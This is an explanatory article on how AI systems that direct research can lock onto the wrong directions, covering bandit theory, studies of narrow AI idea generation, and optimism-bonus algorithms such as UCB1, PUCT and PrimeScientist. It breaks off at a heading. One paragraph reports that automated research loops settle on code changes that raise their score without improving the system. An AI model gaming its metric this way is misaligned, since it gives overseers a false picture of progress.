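# Exploration Quotas and Novelty Rewards for Research Directed by AI

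## How can an AI that directs research get stuck on the wrong directions?

An exploration quota reserves part of a research budget for work that whoever allocates the money considers unpromising. A novelty reward gives work credit for being unlike earlier work, regardless of its results. Both respond to an old problem in the theory of learning, which is that someone who learns only from the options they choose may never find out that an option they rejected was better. Human funders have always had this problem, and AI systems now have it too because they have begun to make some of the decisions about what to study.

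The AI company Anthropic gave one public estimate of how much research AI now leads in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August and was fully autonomous in none of it, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise, as IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, counts the choice of research direction among the decisions that pass to the AI at this stage. However, the 26% covers all kinds of tasks, so it does not measure how much of the research budget Claude allocates.

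The allocator is whatever divides the budget. It may be a person or a committee, but here it is usually an AI system. A direction is a line of research large enough for many experiments, rather than a single experiment or idea. The allocator's prior is its belief about how productive a direction will be before it has tested that direction.

### The bandit problem

Statisticians and economists study this situation as the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." A gambler chooses one of several machines with unknown payout rates on each turn, and sees what that machine pays but not what the others would have paid. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) gives a business example of the same one-sided evidence, in which a firm sets high prices and therefore observes demand only at high prices.

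The usual yardstick of performance is regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the best direction pays μ* per experiment on average, and the allocator's choice at step t pays μ(t) on average, then regret after T experiments is

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

The growth rate of regret matters most. If an allocator eventually finds the best direction and stays with it, its regret flattens out, or at least grows more slowly than the number of experiments, T. If regret keeps growing in proportion to T, the allocator is losing about as much on its thousandth experiment as on its tenth.

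### An error that fits all the evidence

Suppose there are two directions, A and B. In direction A, 30% of experiments give a useful result, and the allocator has an accurate estimate of this rate from long experience. It estimates the rate for direction B at 10%, but the true rate is 60%.

An allocator that always funds whatever looks best will fund A. After 1,000 experiments it has about 300 useful results, as it forecast. Funding B would have produced about 600, so the allocator's regret is about 300 and grows by another 0.3 with each experiment. Its records don't reveal this, because they would look the same if B really did produce only 0.1 useful results per experiment, in which case regret would be zero. An auditor who checked the allocator's forecasts against its results would find no fault in either case.

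Ten experiments on B would probably be enough to correct the error. They would produce at least four useful results about 95% of the time, which would be unlikely if B's payoff were really 0.1. If the low estimate were right, running them would lose the allocator only two useful results on average. The allocator never runs them because, by its own estimates, each one would be a small waste.

Game theorists call this kind of resting point a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play actually takes, though they may be wrong about anything off that path (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). The research example is the simplest version, with one player and nature as the opponent. Funding A is the best response to the belief that B yields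 0.1. The allocator's belief about A is true, and its false belief about B is never corrected because it never funds B. A Nash equilibrium would require a best response to what B really yields, so the allocator would have to fund B.

What the allocator can observe therefore matters a good deal. Formenti (2026) proves in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that, for a variant of the concept, more informative feedback shrinks the set of behaviours that can persist in this way. If another laboratory worked on B and published its results, the equilibrium in the example would end without the allocator spending anything. The problem is worst when nobody else is investigating the neglected direction, or when everyone else shares the allocator's prior.

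### Why a patient learner can also stop too early

Planning ahead does not remove the risk of getting stuck. The allocator in the example looks only at the next experiment, and Dai and colleagues note that a rule of this kind can lock in too early because it ignores what a test would teach. An allocator with more foresight would treat a test of B as an investment. But the economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a learner who plans ahead optimally, and gives full weight to the value of information, can still settle permanently on the worse option. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, place his paper in a literature showing that agents may optimally end up with incorrect beliefs if experimentation is costly.

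The reason is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the allocator's estimate of 0.1 for B is an average over two possibilities. There is a 1/6 chance that B is a good direction whose experiments succeed 60% of the time, and a 5/6 chance that it is barren and its experiments never succeed. A single success would therefore prove that B is good. Suppose also that the allocator values a payoff one experiment later at 90% of the same payoff now.

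The first test of B has an expected yield of 0.1, which is 0.2 less than the 0.3 expected from A. The test has a 10% chance of success, which would raise the expected yield of every later experiment from 0.3 to 0.6. With the discounting, that improvement is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 today, so a 10% chance of it is worth 0.27. The test is worth making because 0.27 is more than the 0.2 given up.

If the first test of B fails, the probability that B is good drops by Bayes' rule from 1/6 to 2/27, or about 7%, and the expected payoff of another experiment on B drops to 0.044. A second test would give up 0.256 for an expected gain of 0.12, so the allocator returns to A. Experiments on A carry no information about B, so its estimate for B never changes again, and neither does its choice. If B is good, an allocator that reasons without mistakes therefore still has a 40% chance of abandoning the better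 direction permanently, because that is the chance that the first test fails.

A more patient allocator is less likely to abandon a good B. If it values a payoff one experiment later at 99% of an immediate one, it gives up on B only after three failures in a row, which happens to a good B with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. This chance keeps shrinking as the discounting weakens, but it stays above zero for any allocator that discounts at all, because an unlucky run of failures can still make the allocator expect too little from another test to justify running it.

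The policy is optimal only relative to the prior. If one in six directions that look like B are good, then stopping after one failure is the best policy on average, even though it occasionally loses a good direction. If the prior is too pessimistic, the calculation is still carried out correctly but starts from the wrong probability. With the 90% discounting, an allocator that gives B a 10% chance of being good never tests it, because the first test is worthwhile only above a chance of about 13.5%. Most of the damage in this example comes from the prior, and better planning cannot repair it.

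The optimal plan is also usually too hard to compute. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem has an exact solution in special cases, such as independent options with discounted payoffs, but is intractable in general, notably when a result on one option gives information about others. Research directions are seldom independent in this sense. In practice, an allocator needs a rule of thumb for when to test, and its behavior depends heavily on the rule it uses.

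### When testing continues and the error stays

In both examples so far, the truth was among the allocator's hypotheses, or could have been with a less rigid prior, and enough experiments on B would have revealed it. A different problem arises when all of the allocator's hypotheses are wrong. Economists call its model misspecified in that case, and more data may not help.

Esponda and Pouzo define the resting point of such a learner as a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It has two conditions. The learner's strategy is optimal given its belief, and the belief puts all its weight on the hypotheses that come closest to the truth among those the learner considers possible. "Closest" has an exact meaning. For each hypothesis θ one computes

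K(θ) = Σ σ(a) · D(a, θ),

where σ(a) is the share of the time the learner takes action a and D(a, θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly θ predicts the outcomes of that action. The belief settles on whichever θ makes K smallest. Because the weights σ(a) come from the learner's own behaviour, the learner's choices help to determine which wrong hypothesis fits best. Self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the truth is on the learner's list but the data cannot single it out.

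In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises, and watches the next performance. The two performances are independent, so a poor one tends to be followed by a better one whatever the instructor does. The instructor doesn't consider this possibility, and assumes that any change is the effect of the feedback plus noise. Criticism appears to work because it mostly follows bad performances, and praise appears to do harm because it mostly follows good ones. The instructor regularly uses both and sees many results from each, but no amount of such data will correct the mistake. A research allocator could make the same mistake if it changes a team's method after every bad run, sees an improvement, and credits the change.

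The same thing can happen in a choice between directions. Dai and colleagues study a learner that weighs two hypotheses, both wrong, and chooses by Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best given current beliefs. Such a learner keeps trying other options as long as it has doubts. Suppose the true payoffs are again 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, but one hypothesis puts them at 0.35 and 0.1 and the other at 0 and 0.5. Results from A then support the first hypothesis, under which A is better, and results from B support the second, under which B is better. The learner ends up certain of one of them, and chance in the early results determines which. If it becomes certain of the first, it almost always funds A, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

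They also find a case in which the learner never settles. This happens when each hypothesis overrates the direction it favours, so that funding that direction produces evidence against the hypothesis. Beliefs swing back and forth indefinitely, the worse direction keeps receiving a fixed share of the budget, and regret again grows in proportion to time. The learner is hardly locked in, since it keeps returning to both directions, but the case shows that steady experimentation does not guarantee learning which direction is better.

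### Three causes of lock-in

Lock-in here means that an AI keeps concentrating on some research directions when better evidence about the others would lead it to shift its effort. An AI that puts everything into the best direction is not locked in, since that is the right allocation. Lock-in can happen in three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The allocator may have a direction on its list but leave it untested, or test it so little that unlucky results lead it to drop the direction. Direction B was in this position throughout the first two examples. The allocator lacks data that it could get by running a modest number of experiments. Most bandit theory deals with this cause of getting stuck, and a rule that forces or encourages testing is most likely to help here.

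A direction that nobody proposes is a harder case. The bandit problem starts from a fixed list of options, and an allocator cannot raise its estimate of an option that isn't on the list. Regret, as people usually calculate it, also leaves out the loss. Suppose that a third direction, C, would yield 0.9 but nobody proposes it. An allocator that discovers B and funds nothing else has no further regret measured against its list, although it forgoes 0.3 on every experiment. There is some reason to expect AI systems to miss directions in this way, because they may search more narrowly than people do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's figures, warns that ideas become homogeneous over time when everyone uses the same or similar models, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI-led research.

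Finally, the allocator may test a direction thoroughly but measure its payoff wrongly. Suppose B's true payoff is still 0.6, but two thirds of its useful results arrive after the allocator has stopped counting, as can easily happen with research that takes a long time to produce results. The allocator then records a payoff of 0.2. Its estimate will typically be within about 0.04 of that figure after 100 experiments on B, and within about 0.013 after 1,000. The allocator was unsure about B at the start, but now it is confident that B is worse than A. A rule that sent more experiments to B would only strengthen this error. Narayanan argues that in research generally, productivity gains are visible at once while true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so people end up optimising for the wrong thing. An allocator that learns from whatever it can count this month can make the same mistake,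 and the remedy has to start with what it counts and how long it waits.

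## Do AI research agents search more narrowly than people?

If AI systems come up with fewer kinds of project than people do, some directions will never reach the allocator's list. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 research ideas written by AI agents with papers by human scientists. On average, the AI ideas were more like one another than the papers were, and they stayed closer to the literature the agents started from.

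### How Tang and Yang compared ideas with papers

They first grouped papers from the Semantic Scholar database that cite the same earlier work. This gave them 155 research areas, such as offshore wind power and pancreatic cancer treatment, in 12 fields. They then drew 11,520 sets of five related "seed" papers from these areas. In each run, an agent received the titles and abstracts of one set and proposed one idea.

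The agents came from five frameworks, programs that organise calls to a language model. The simplest made a single call. AI Scientist had the model criticise and revise its idea over five rounds, while ResearchAgent worked from a problem to a method to an experiment and scored candidates along the way. Agent Laboratory used a dialogue between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", and Co-Scientist generated rival hypotheses and ranked them in a tournament. All but the simplest could search for more papers, but only for those available when the seed papers came out. Tang and Yang ran every framework with five language models. Four were open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which produced only about 1% of the ideas because of its cost.

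To put proposals and finished papers on the same footing, they had a language model extract the research question and method from each. They then converted the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point the same way and grows as the texts diverge. Breadth is the average distance over all pairs of ideas in a research area:

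Breadth = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − eᵢ·eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j,

where n is the number of ideas and eᵢ is the embedding of idea i, scaled to length 1. Exploration distance is the cosine distance from an idea to the average of its five seed papers. A further measure, frontier coverage, uses keywords. Tang and Yang took the most frequent tenth of keywords in each field's human papers from the following year, and counted how many of them appeared anywhere in the AI ideas.

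| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Human papers used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | Seed papers from the same area |
| Distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing at least one seed paper |
| Coverage of next year's frontier keywords | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing at least one seed paper |

The AI ideas had 7.5% less breadth than the human papers and were about 21% closer to the seed papers. All five frameworks scored lower than the human papers on all three measures.

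Every framework's prompt already called for novelty. Agent Laboratory's prompt required an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", and its ideas moved farthest from the seed papers, at 0.382. But its ideas also had the lowest breadth of any framework's, at 0.541, so they seem to have moved in similar directions, possibly because the prompt also required agents in every field to specify which machine learning models and datasets they would use.

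An instruction to be novel applies to each idea separately, so it does not guarantee that the whole collection will be broad. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas could each score as novel against the literature and still follow a handful of templates. In an example from Tang and Yang, one set of seed papers dealt with machine learning on graphs and included a method based on random walks and another based on polynomials. All five frameworks, using the same language model, proposed ideas that used random walks, polynomials or both, and three of the ideas were named PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR and PolyDiff-GNN.

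Tang and Yang also had a language model check what was new in each idea. About 90.4% of the ideas contained a method absent from the seed papers, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. The small share of new questions may matter more to an allocator than the gap in breadth, because a new question can open a new direction, while a new method for a familiar question is often just another experiment within an existing one.

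### Weaknesses of the comparison

Embedding distance is a proxy for what an allocator cares about, because it reflects a proposal's subject, and two proposals on the same subject can make opposite bets about what will work. It is also hard to say how much variety a gap of 0.045 represents. As a check, Tang and Yang measured the average distance from each idea to the centre of its group, and again found the AI ideas closer together, at 0.340 against 0.362. This adds little, because in a large group that average is roughly 1 − √(1 − breadth). Breadths of 0.554 and 0.599 would give 0.33 and 0.37, close to the measured values.

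Some of the gap in distance probably comes from the prompts. Most of them included an instruction to build on the seed papers, and an idea that blends five papers will tend to lie near their average. A later human paper had to cite only one of the five, perhaps in passing. Blending would also pull ideas towards the middle of their research area, reducing their breadth. Human scientists given the same five abstracts and instructions might also have scored lower, but the study did not include such a group.

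The human papers had also been through selection. Researchers had chosen to pursue the ideas, found the resources and obtained publishable results, whereas Tang and Yang counted every valid AI proposal. It isn't clear which way this biases the comparison. Reviewers may reject work that repeats earlier papers, which would make the published record more varied than the ideas behind it. But scientists also favour familiar ideas, which could have the opposite effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate AI hypotheses derived from their own papers, and found them more willing to adopt the ones that resembled their own ideas.

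The papers in a research area come from many groups with different training, equipment and data. One person producing hundreds of ideas would probably repeat themselves too. Tang and Yang therefore show that a few AI models explore a narrower range of ideas than a research community, but leave open whether a model is narrower than an individual scientist. The comparison with a community is still the relevant one for a laboratory that wants a few models to do the work of many researchers.

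Most of the models were small by the standards of 2026, so stronger ones might do better, but the limited evidence from GPT-5.4 does not show this. Its ideas had a breadth of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. Bao and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They collected hypotheses from 26 models and found that models that answer directly clustered around similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, ranged more widely. Model size alone did not explain the difference. They could not robustly conclude whether reasoning models were narrower than humans.

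They did find that all the models, including systems that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses even less often than scientists, who seldom propose them. A null hypothesis states that an effect or relationship does not exist. Such proposals would be useful to an allocator because a well-designed test of one can show that a popular direction is unproductive.

Mathematics is the exception in Tang and Yang's results on breadth. The AI ideas there were slightly more varied than the human papers, but the difference of 0.008 was not statistically significant. The AI ideas were still closer to the seed papers than the human papers were, and they covered fewer of the next year's keywords.

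### What happens when scientists use AI tools

More of the evidence concerns human scientists who use AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., Nature) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, about 311,000 of which used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. But as a group, the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Scientists who cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another's work.

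Hao and colleagues measured how much topical ground papers cover by embedding them, drawing random batches, and taking the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was lower for AI papers than for other papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields. The likely reason is the availability of data, since topics with abundant data attracted more AI research, while a topic's inherent popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to how much AI research it attracted.

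People chose the topics in this study, and most of the AI tools were older machine learning methods for analysing data, such as image classifiers. The narrowing is consistent with researchers moving to topics where a tool quickly produces publishable results. An AI allocator with similar rewards might also favour such topics, but Hao and colleagues did not test this. They also left out computer science and mathematics, and acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI use caused the differences.

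In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) also found that AI-based research covered fewer topics than other research, using a collection of 227 million works. They identified AI use by a different method, but both studies rely on the OpenAlex database, so their results are not fully independent.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI adoption to papers that combine existing knowledge in more unusual ways. This finding and the narrowing can both be true, because each paper may be more original while the papers as a group cover fewer areas.

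AI can also draw people towards neglected subjects. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the release of three-dimensional protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before the release rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. The increase fits the explanation based on data, since AlphaFold supplied data where it had been missing.

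### Why a better tool can reduce novelty

Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models how AI changes a scientist's choice between novel and incremental projects. Questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions have similar answers. A known answer therefore helps people to guess the answers nearby, but the guesses get worse with distance. The scientist chooses how far beyond the last known answer to work, and this distance, d, is the novelty of the project. Without AI, a discovery up to distance 3q is worth

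V(d) = d − d²/(6q),

where q is the most uncertainty that users of the research will accept before they stop relying on a guess. The first term is the new ground that the discovery opens up, and the second is the loss from having to guess the answers in between. The value is highest at d = 3q.

The AI tool in this model perfectly answers every question between two known points if the points are no farther apart than the tool's range. A project within that range is worth the full d, because nobody has to guess. The tool adds nothing to a project beyond its range, so that project is still worth V(d).

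Suppose q = 1 and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, the scientist works at distance 3, for a value of 3 − 9/6 = 1.5. A tool with a range of 1 makes no difference, because a project at distance 1 is worth only 1. If the range is 2, the scientist works at distance 2 instead, where the project is worth 2, so novelty falls by a third. If the range is 4, the scientist works at distance 4. As the tool improves, novelty is first unchanged, then drops, then rises above its original level. Gans finds that the drop occurs only if research is cheap enough.

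In the example, the less novel project is also the more valuable one, and Gans treats this response as a gain in efficiency. But the scientist considers only the immediate value of a discovery. A planner who also counted the later discoveries it makes possible would keep choosing more distant projects until the tool had a longer range, so for some tools scientists choose less novelty than the planner would.

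More novelty is not always better. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a follow-up model by Gans implies that highly capable AI can slow economic growth by encouraging so much exploration that knowledge becomes sparse.

Gans assumes that the AI can only fill in gaps between known results and that human scientists choose the projects. Both assumptions limit how far the model applies to AIs that choose projects themselves. Such an AI would face a similar trade-off if it favoured projects whose results its own tools could exploit, but Gans does not model that case.

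### When narrow search is a mistake

A narrow search can still produce major results. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That month Alman and Vassilevska Williams also published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which presents an Anthropic model's proof refuting two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. Both proofs gave new answers to old questions, the kind of novelty that Tang and Yang found most often. The second refuted assumptions that many specialists took for granted, though the AI did not have to pose a question of its own.

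These successes are easier to get in mathematics than in most research, because experts had already identified the questions as important and a proof can settle them. An allocator deciding which unproven direction deserves several years of work has neither advantage.

Narrowness alone does not show that an AI is locked in, because the directions it left out may be no better. None of these studies funded those directions to see what they would yield. Frontier coverage cannot show this either, because it measures agreement with what people went on to study. An AI would score badly whether it deliberately avoided crowded topics or overlooked good ones.

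Tang and Yang also tried to estimate how influential the ideas would be. They gave each idea the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers, adjusted for research area and year. AI ideas averaged 0.387, compared with 0.492 for later human papers. GPT-5.4's ideas had low breadth but scored about as well as the human papers. But when Tang and Yang tested the method on existing papers, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.166 with actual citations, accounting for about 3% of the variation.

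An AI can also narrow its search because it has found a reliable way to raise its score. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) examines automated research loops, in which an AI system repeatedly changes code and measures the result. Such a loop can settle on a few kinds of change that reliably raise the score without improving the underlying system. Someone who looked only at the variety of changes could not tell this loop from one that had found the best approach. They would need an independent measure of progress and results from some of the options the loop had stopped trying.

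## What does an optimism bonus do for a neglected direction?

An optimism bonus is an amount the allocator adds to a direction's estimated payoff, with larger bonuses for directions it has tried less. The allocator then funds the direction with the highest total. A direction can have the highest total because its results are good, or because it has too few results to rule out a high payoff. A low estimate based on little evidence therefore no longer permanently excludes a direction.

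### From a margin of error to a rule

The bonus is usually based on a margin of error. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the allocator has averaged n results from a direction, the average falls short of the true payoff by c or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nc²). This is the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, a standard result in probability. To keep that probability to at most 1/t⁴ after t experiments in total, the allocator can set c to √(2 ln t / n). Adding this margin to the average gives an upper confidence bound, which the true payoff is very unlikely to exceed.

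Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, call the resulting rule UCB1. The allocator tests every direction once, and after that always funds the one with the highest value of

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the direction's average result so far. The bonus shrinks as the direction's own trials accumulate and grows slowly with the total number of experiments, so a direction that the allocator leaves alone gradually gains on the others until it gets another trial. The allocator's prior does not appear in the formula at all. A pessimistic prior, which in the earlier example could stop even a far-sighted allocator from ever testing direction B, has no effect on UCB1.

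Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1 wastes few trials on worse directions in the long run. Let Δ be the difference in average payoff between the best direction and a worse one, and let T be the total number of experiments. UCB1 can fund the worse direction only if the best one has had unusually bad luck, the worse one has had unusually good luck, or the worse one has had so few trials that its margin of error is still more than Δ/2. The rule sets its margins of error wide enough to make the first two cases rare, and the third can't occur once the worse direction has had 8 ln T / Δ² trials. The expected number of trials of the worse direction is therefore at most 8 ln T / Δ² plus about 4.

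In the first example of lock-in, A averaged 0.3 useful results per experiment and B averaged 0.6. Over 10,000 experiments, an allocator stuck on A would lose 3,000 useful results, whereas UCB1's expected loss is at most about 250.

### The price of the escape

Now suppose A has had 100 trials with an average of 0.3, and B has had two trials, both failures. A's total is 0.3 + √(2 ln 102 / 100), or 0.60. B's is 0 + √(2 ln 102 / 2), or 2.15, so B gets the next experiment. If B keeps failing, its bonus falls each time, but the allocator still chooses it for 24 trials in a row. B has then had 26 trials, and its total of 0.610 is finally below A's 0.611, so the allocator returns to A.

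If B really succeeds 60% of the time, the chance that it fails all 24 experiments is less than one in a billion, and there is a 99% chance of a success within the first five, so the two early failures do no lasting harm. If B never succeeds, the allocator has given up about seven useful results that A would have produced in those 24 experiments. It would also keep testing B. With A still averaging 0.3, B would receive about 78 of the first 1,000 experiments and about 157 of the first 10,000.

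The number of experiments that go to barren directions rises steeply with the number of directions. Suppose the list holds A and twenty barren directions, and the allocator starts with no results. UCB1 would use about 820 of its first 1,000 experiments on the barren ones, roughly 41 on each. It would eventually concentrate on A, but few research programmes can run a thousand full experiments before that even begins.

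UCB1 gives B so many trials largely because its standard of proof is very strict. After 102 experiments, it allows a chance of error of about one in 100 million. Auer and colleagues also tried UCB1-Tuned, a version with a smaller bonus that depends on how much a direction's results vary. In the example, it would give B six more trials instead of 24, and if B were good, it would fail all six only 0.4% of the time. UCB1-Tuned did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all of their simulations, although they could not prove a bound on its regret.

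Their proofs also assume that each direction's average payoff stays the same over time. But a research direction may stop producing results, or become productive when someone invents a new instrument. Because UCB1 averages all past results, a long record of failures will keep a direction's estimate low long after it becomes productive.

### Bonuses in a tree of plans

Research plans tend to branch. A team tries one approach, thinks of three modifications, tries one of those, and so on. The computer scientists Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári adapted the optimism bonus to this kind of search in 2006, in an algorithm called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). Each fork in the tree becomes a small bandit problem. Starting at the root, the algorithm picks the branch with the highest value of

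Q + c·√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average result found anywhere along that branch, n is the number of times the search has gone down it, and N is the number of times the search has reached the fork. It repeats this at every fork until it arrives at an untried plan, tests that plan, and updates the averages all the way back to the root. With c = √2, the formula at each fork is exactly UCB1.

UCT gives an untried branch an unlimited bonus, so it tries every branch at a fork once before it repeats any. That is impractical in games such as Go, where a position may allow hundreds of moves. A later formula, PUCT, which the game-playing program AlphaZero made popular, therefore multiplies the bonus by a prior. In its common form the score is

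Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n),

where P is the probability that a trained network gives the move before any search.

This makes the bonus much weaker for a neglected direction, because its size now depends on the opinion it was supposed to correct. Suppose again that A averages 0.3, with c = 1 and untried directions starting at a value of zero. If the prior gives B a probability of 5% and A the rest, B gets its first test after about 69 experiments on A. If the prior gives B 1%, the first test comes after about 1,090 experiments, and if that test fails, the second comes after about 4,000 in total. The bonus still grows without limit, so B is never permanently excluded, but the wait is roughly proportional to 1/P² when P is small. Game programs have this problem even though they can play millions of games, and the Go program KataGo forces extra tries of some moves during training. A research allocator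 that can run only a few dozen experiments will in practice never test the 1% direction.

### PrimeScientist

In *PRIMESCIENTIST*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that combines a tree of plans with a prior. One language model agent, the reflector, writes plans and estimates how promising each one is. Another, the executor, writes the code for a chosen plan, runs the experiments and analyses the results. Both draw on the same budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, so using more tokens to think of alternatives leaves fewer for testing them.

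At each fork the system picks a branch at random, with a probability proportional to a weight. A branch with results has the weight Q^α, where Q is its average result. A branch that the system has not yet tried has the weight

(Q_parent · √P)^α,

where Q_parent is the average result of the branch it grew from and P is the reflector's prior, between 0 and 1. The exponent α is 1 divided by the share of the budget that remains, up to a maximum of 10. It starts at 1, reaches 2 when half the budget has gone, and reaches 10 when a tenth is left.

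Suppose a fork has two branches. One branch's results equal the parent's average, and the other is an untried plan to which the reflector gives a prior of 0.04. Taking the square root raises the prior to 0.2, so the untried plan starts with about a 17% chance of being selected. That chance falls to about 4% with half the budget left, about 0.16% with a quarter left, and about one in ten million with a tenth left.

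The formula contains no term that grows while a plan goes untried. An untried plan's weight cannot exceed the weight its parent's average would give it, and a low prior counts against it more heavily as the budget runs down. A plan that the reflector wrongly dismisses has its best chance at the start, and its chances mostly get worse after that. Testing less near the end does make sense, because little budget remains to exploit a discovery. PrimeScientist keeps alternatives available through random choice, but it would be a weak remedy for a mistaken prior.

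Yu, Bai and colleagues tested the selection rule by replacing it with UCT, a greedy rule that always takes the highest-value branch, or uniform random choice, while keeping everything else fixed. They ran eight tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent had to rediscover published findings about AI in four of them and make a program run faster in the other four. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | PrimeScientist | UCT | Greedy | Random |
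|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | 0.598 | 0.551 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| SECA Hallucination | 0.698 | 0.585 | 0.686 | 0.750 |
| Gaussian Blur | 0.512 | 0.394 | 0.488 | 0.516 |
| QuestBench | 0.682 | 0.649 | 0.600 | 0.545 |

PrimeScientist had the best average, beating UCT on seven tasks and tying on the eighth. Random choice came first on SECA Hallucination, which concerns rewordings that make language models give false answers, and narrowly came first on Gaussian Blur, which concerns the speed of an image filter.

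Each figure in the table comes from a single search, so the ranking on any one task may be luck. A second experiment with the smaller GPT-5-mini gives some reason to think so. It compared PrimeScientist's changing exponent with fixed exponents of 0 (uniform choice), 3 and 10 on six tasks, with three searches for PrimeScientist and two for each of the others. PrimeScientist averaged 0.537, and the fixed exponents averaged 0.502, 0.452 and 0.507 respectively. Uniform choice had the highest score on QuestBench, 0.664 against PrimeScientist's 0.555, although random choice had come last on the same task with GPT-5. Oddly, the exponent of 3 also did worse on average than both 0 and 10.

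UCT was at a disadvantage here for two reasons. First, PrimeScientist made only 10 to 16 attempts per search on the eight tasks. If a dozen attempts are spread evenly over three branches, UCT's bonus for each branch is about 1.1, more than the whole range of possible scores. With a bonus that large, UCT does little more than rotate among the branches, which probably explains why its average was so close to that of random choice. Second, all the versions shared a pruning rule that permanently excludes a plan if its score falls more than 0.05 below its parent's average. No bonus can bring back an excluded plan, so the experiment is a weak test of UCT's main strength, which is returning to a branch after bad early luck.

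Keeping a tree of alternatives seemed to help. Across twelve tasks on AI research, PrimeScientist averaged a score of 0.774 with about 13 attempts, while AutoResearch, a simpler loop that always builds on its current best version, averaged 0.702 with 27. One task accounts for much of the difference in score, and without it the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. On six programming tasks with three searches each, the two systems scored within 0.001 of each other, and PrimeScientist needed about a quarter fewer attempts.

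### A bonus combined with recent progress

The bonus can have more effect when experiments take little compute and a search can run many of them. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, gave each search 500 evaluations on twelve tasks in which a language model tries to speed up a program. They measured efficiency as the best score so far, averaged over the whole run, so a method scores higher if it finds good solutions early.

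They first compared four fixed methods. Greedy search improved many versions separately, beam search kept the current best versions and discarded the rest, tree search followed promising branches, and evolutionary search maintained a varied population. None was the most efficient on every task. Beam search did well where early gains built on one another, as in image blurring. Evolutionary search did well where edits often crashed the program, because the population still contained working versions after a few failures. On an encryption task, greedy search reached the highest final score but beam search got to a good score sooner, so the best method depended on the budget even within a single task.

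An allocator seldom knows in advance which kind of task it has. Yang and Cao therefore built an adaptive policy, called fluid, that runs up to 64 separate chains of edits and gives the next evaluation to the available chain with the highest value of

ρ + q + ½·√(ln(n + 1) / (n_k + 1)).

Here ρ is the fraction of the chain's last five evaluations that improved it, q is its best score relative to the best found by any chain, n is the total number of evaluations, and n_k is the number this chain has received. An untried chain starts with ρ = ½.

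Recent progress can decide which chain is evaluated next. After 100 evaluations, an untried chain that still holds the original program scores about 1.57. The leading chain, which has had 20 evaluations, scores about 1.63 and is chosen again if two of its last five edits were improvements, but if only one was, it scores about 1.43 and the untried chain is chosen instead, even though the leader still has the best program. UCB1 would measure success only by average results, and could keep choosing a direction long after it had stopped improving.

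Fluid had an average efficiency of 0.780 across the tasks, with three runs of each, compared with 0.718 for beam search, the best fixed method. Choosing the best fixed method for each task with hindsight would have given 0.784. The result supports adaptive allocation in general more than it supports the bonus in particular, because fluid also restarts failing chains from an archive of earlier programs, repairs crashed programs, breaks up duplicates and begins with fewer chains. Unlike research directions, the chains all begin from the same program, and nobody believes beforehand that one of them is hopeless.

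### A test on hiring data

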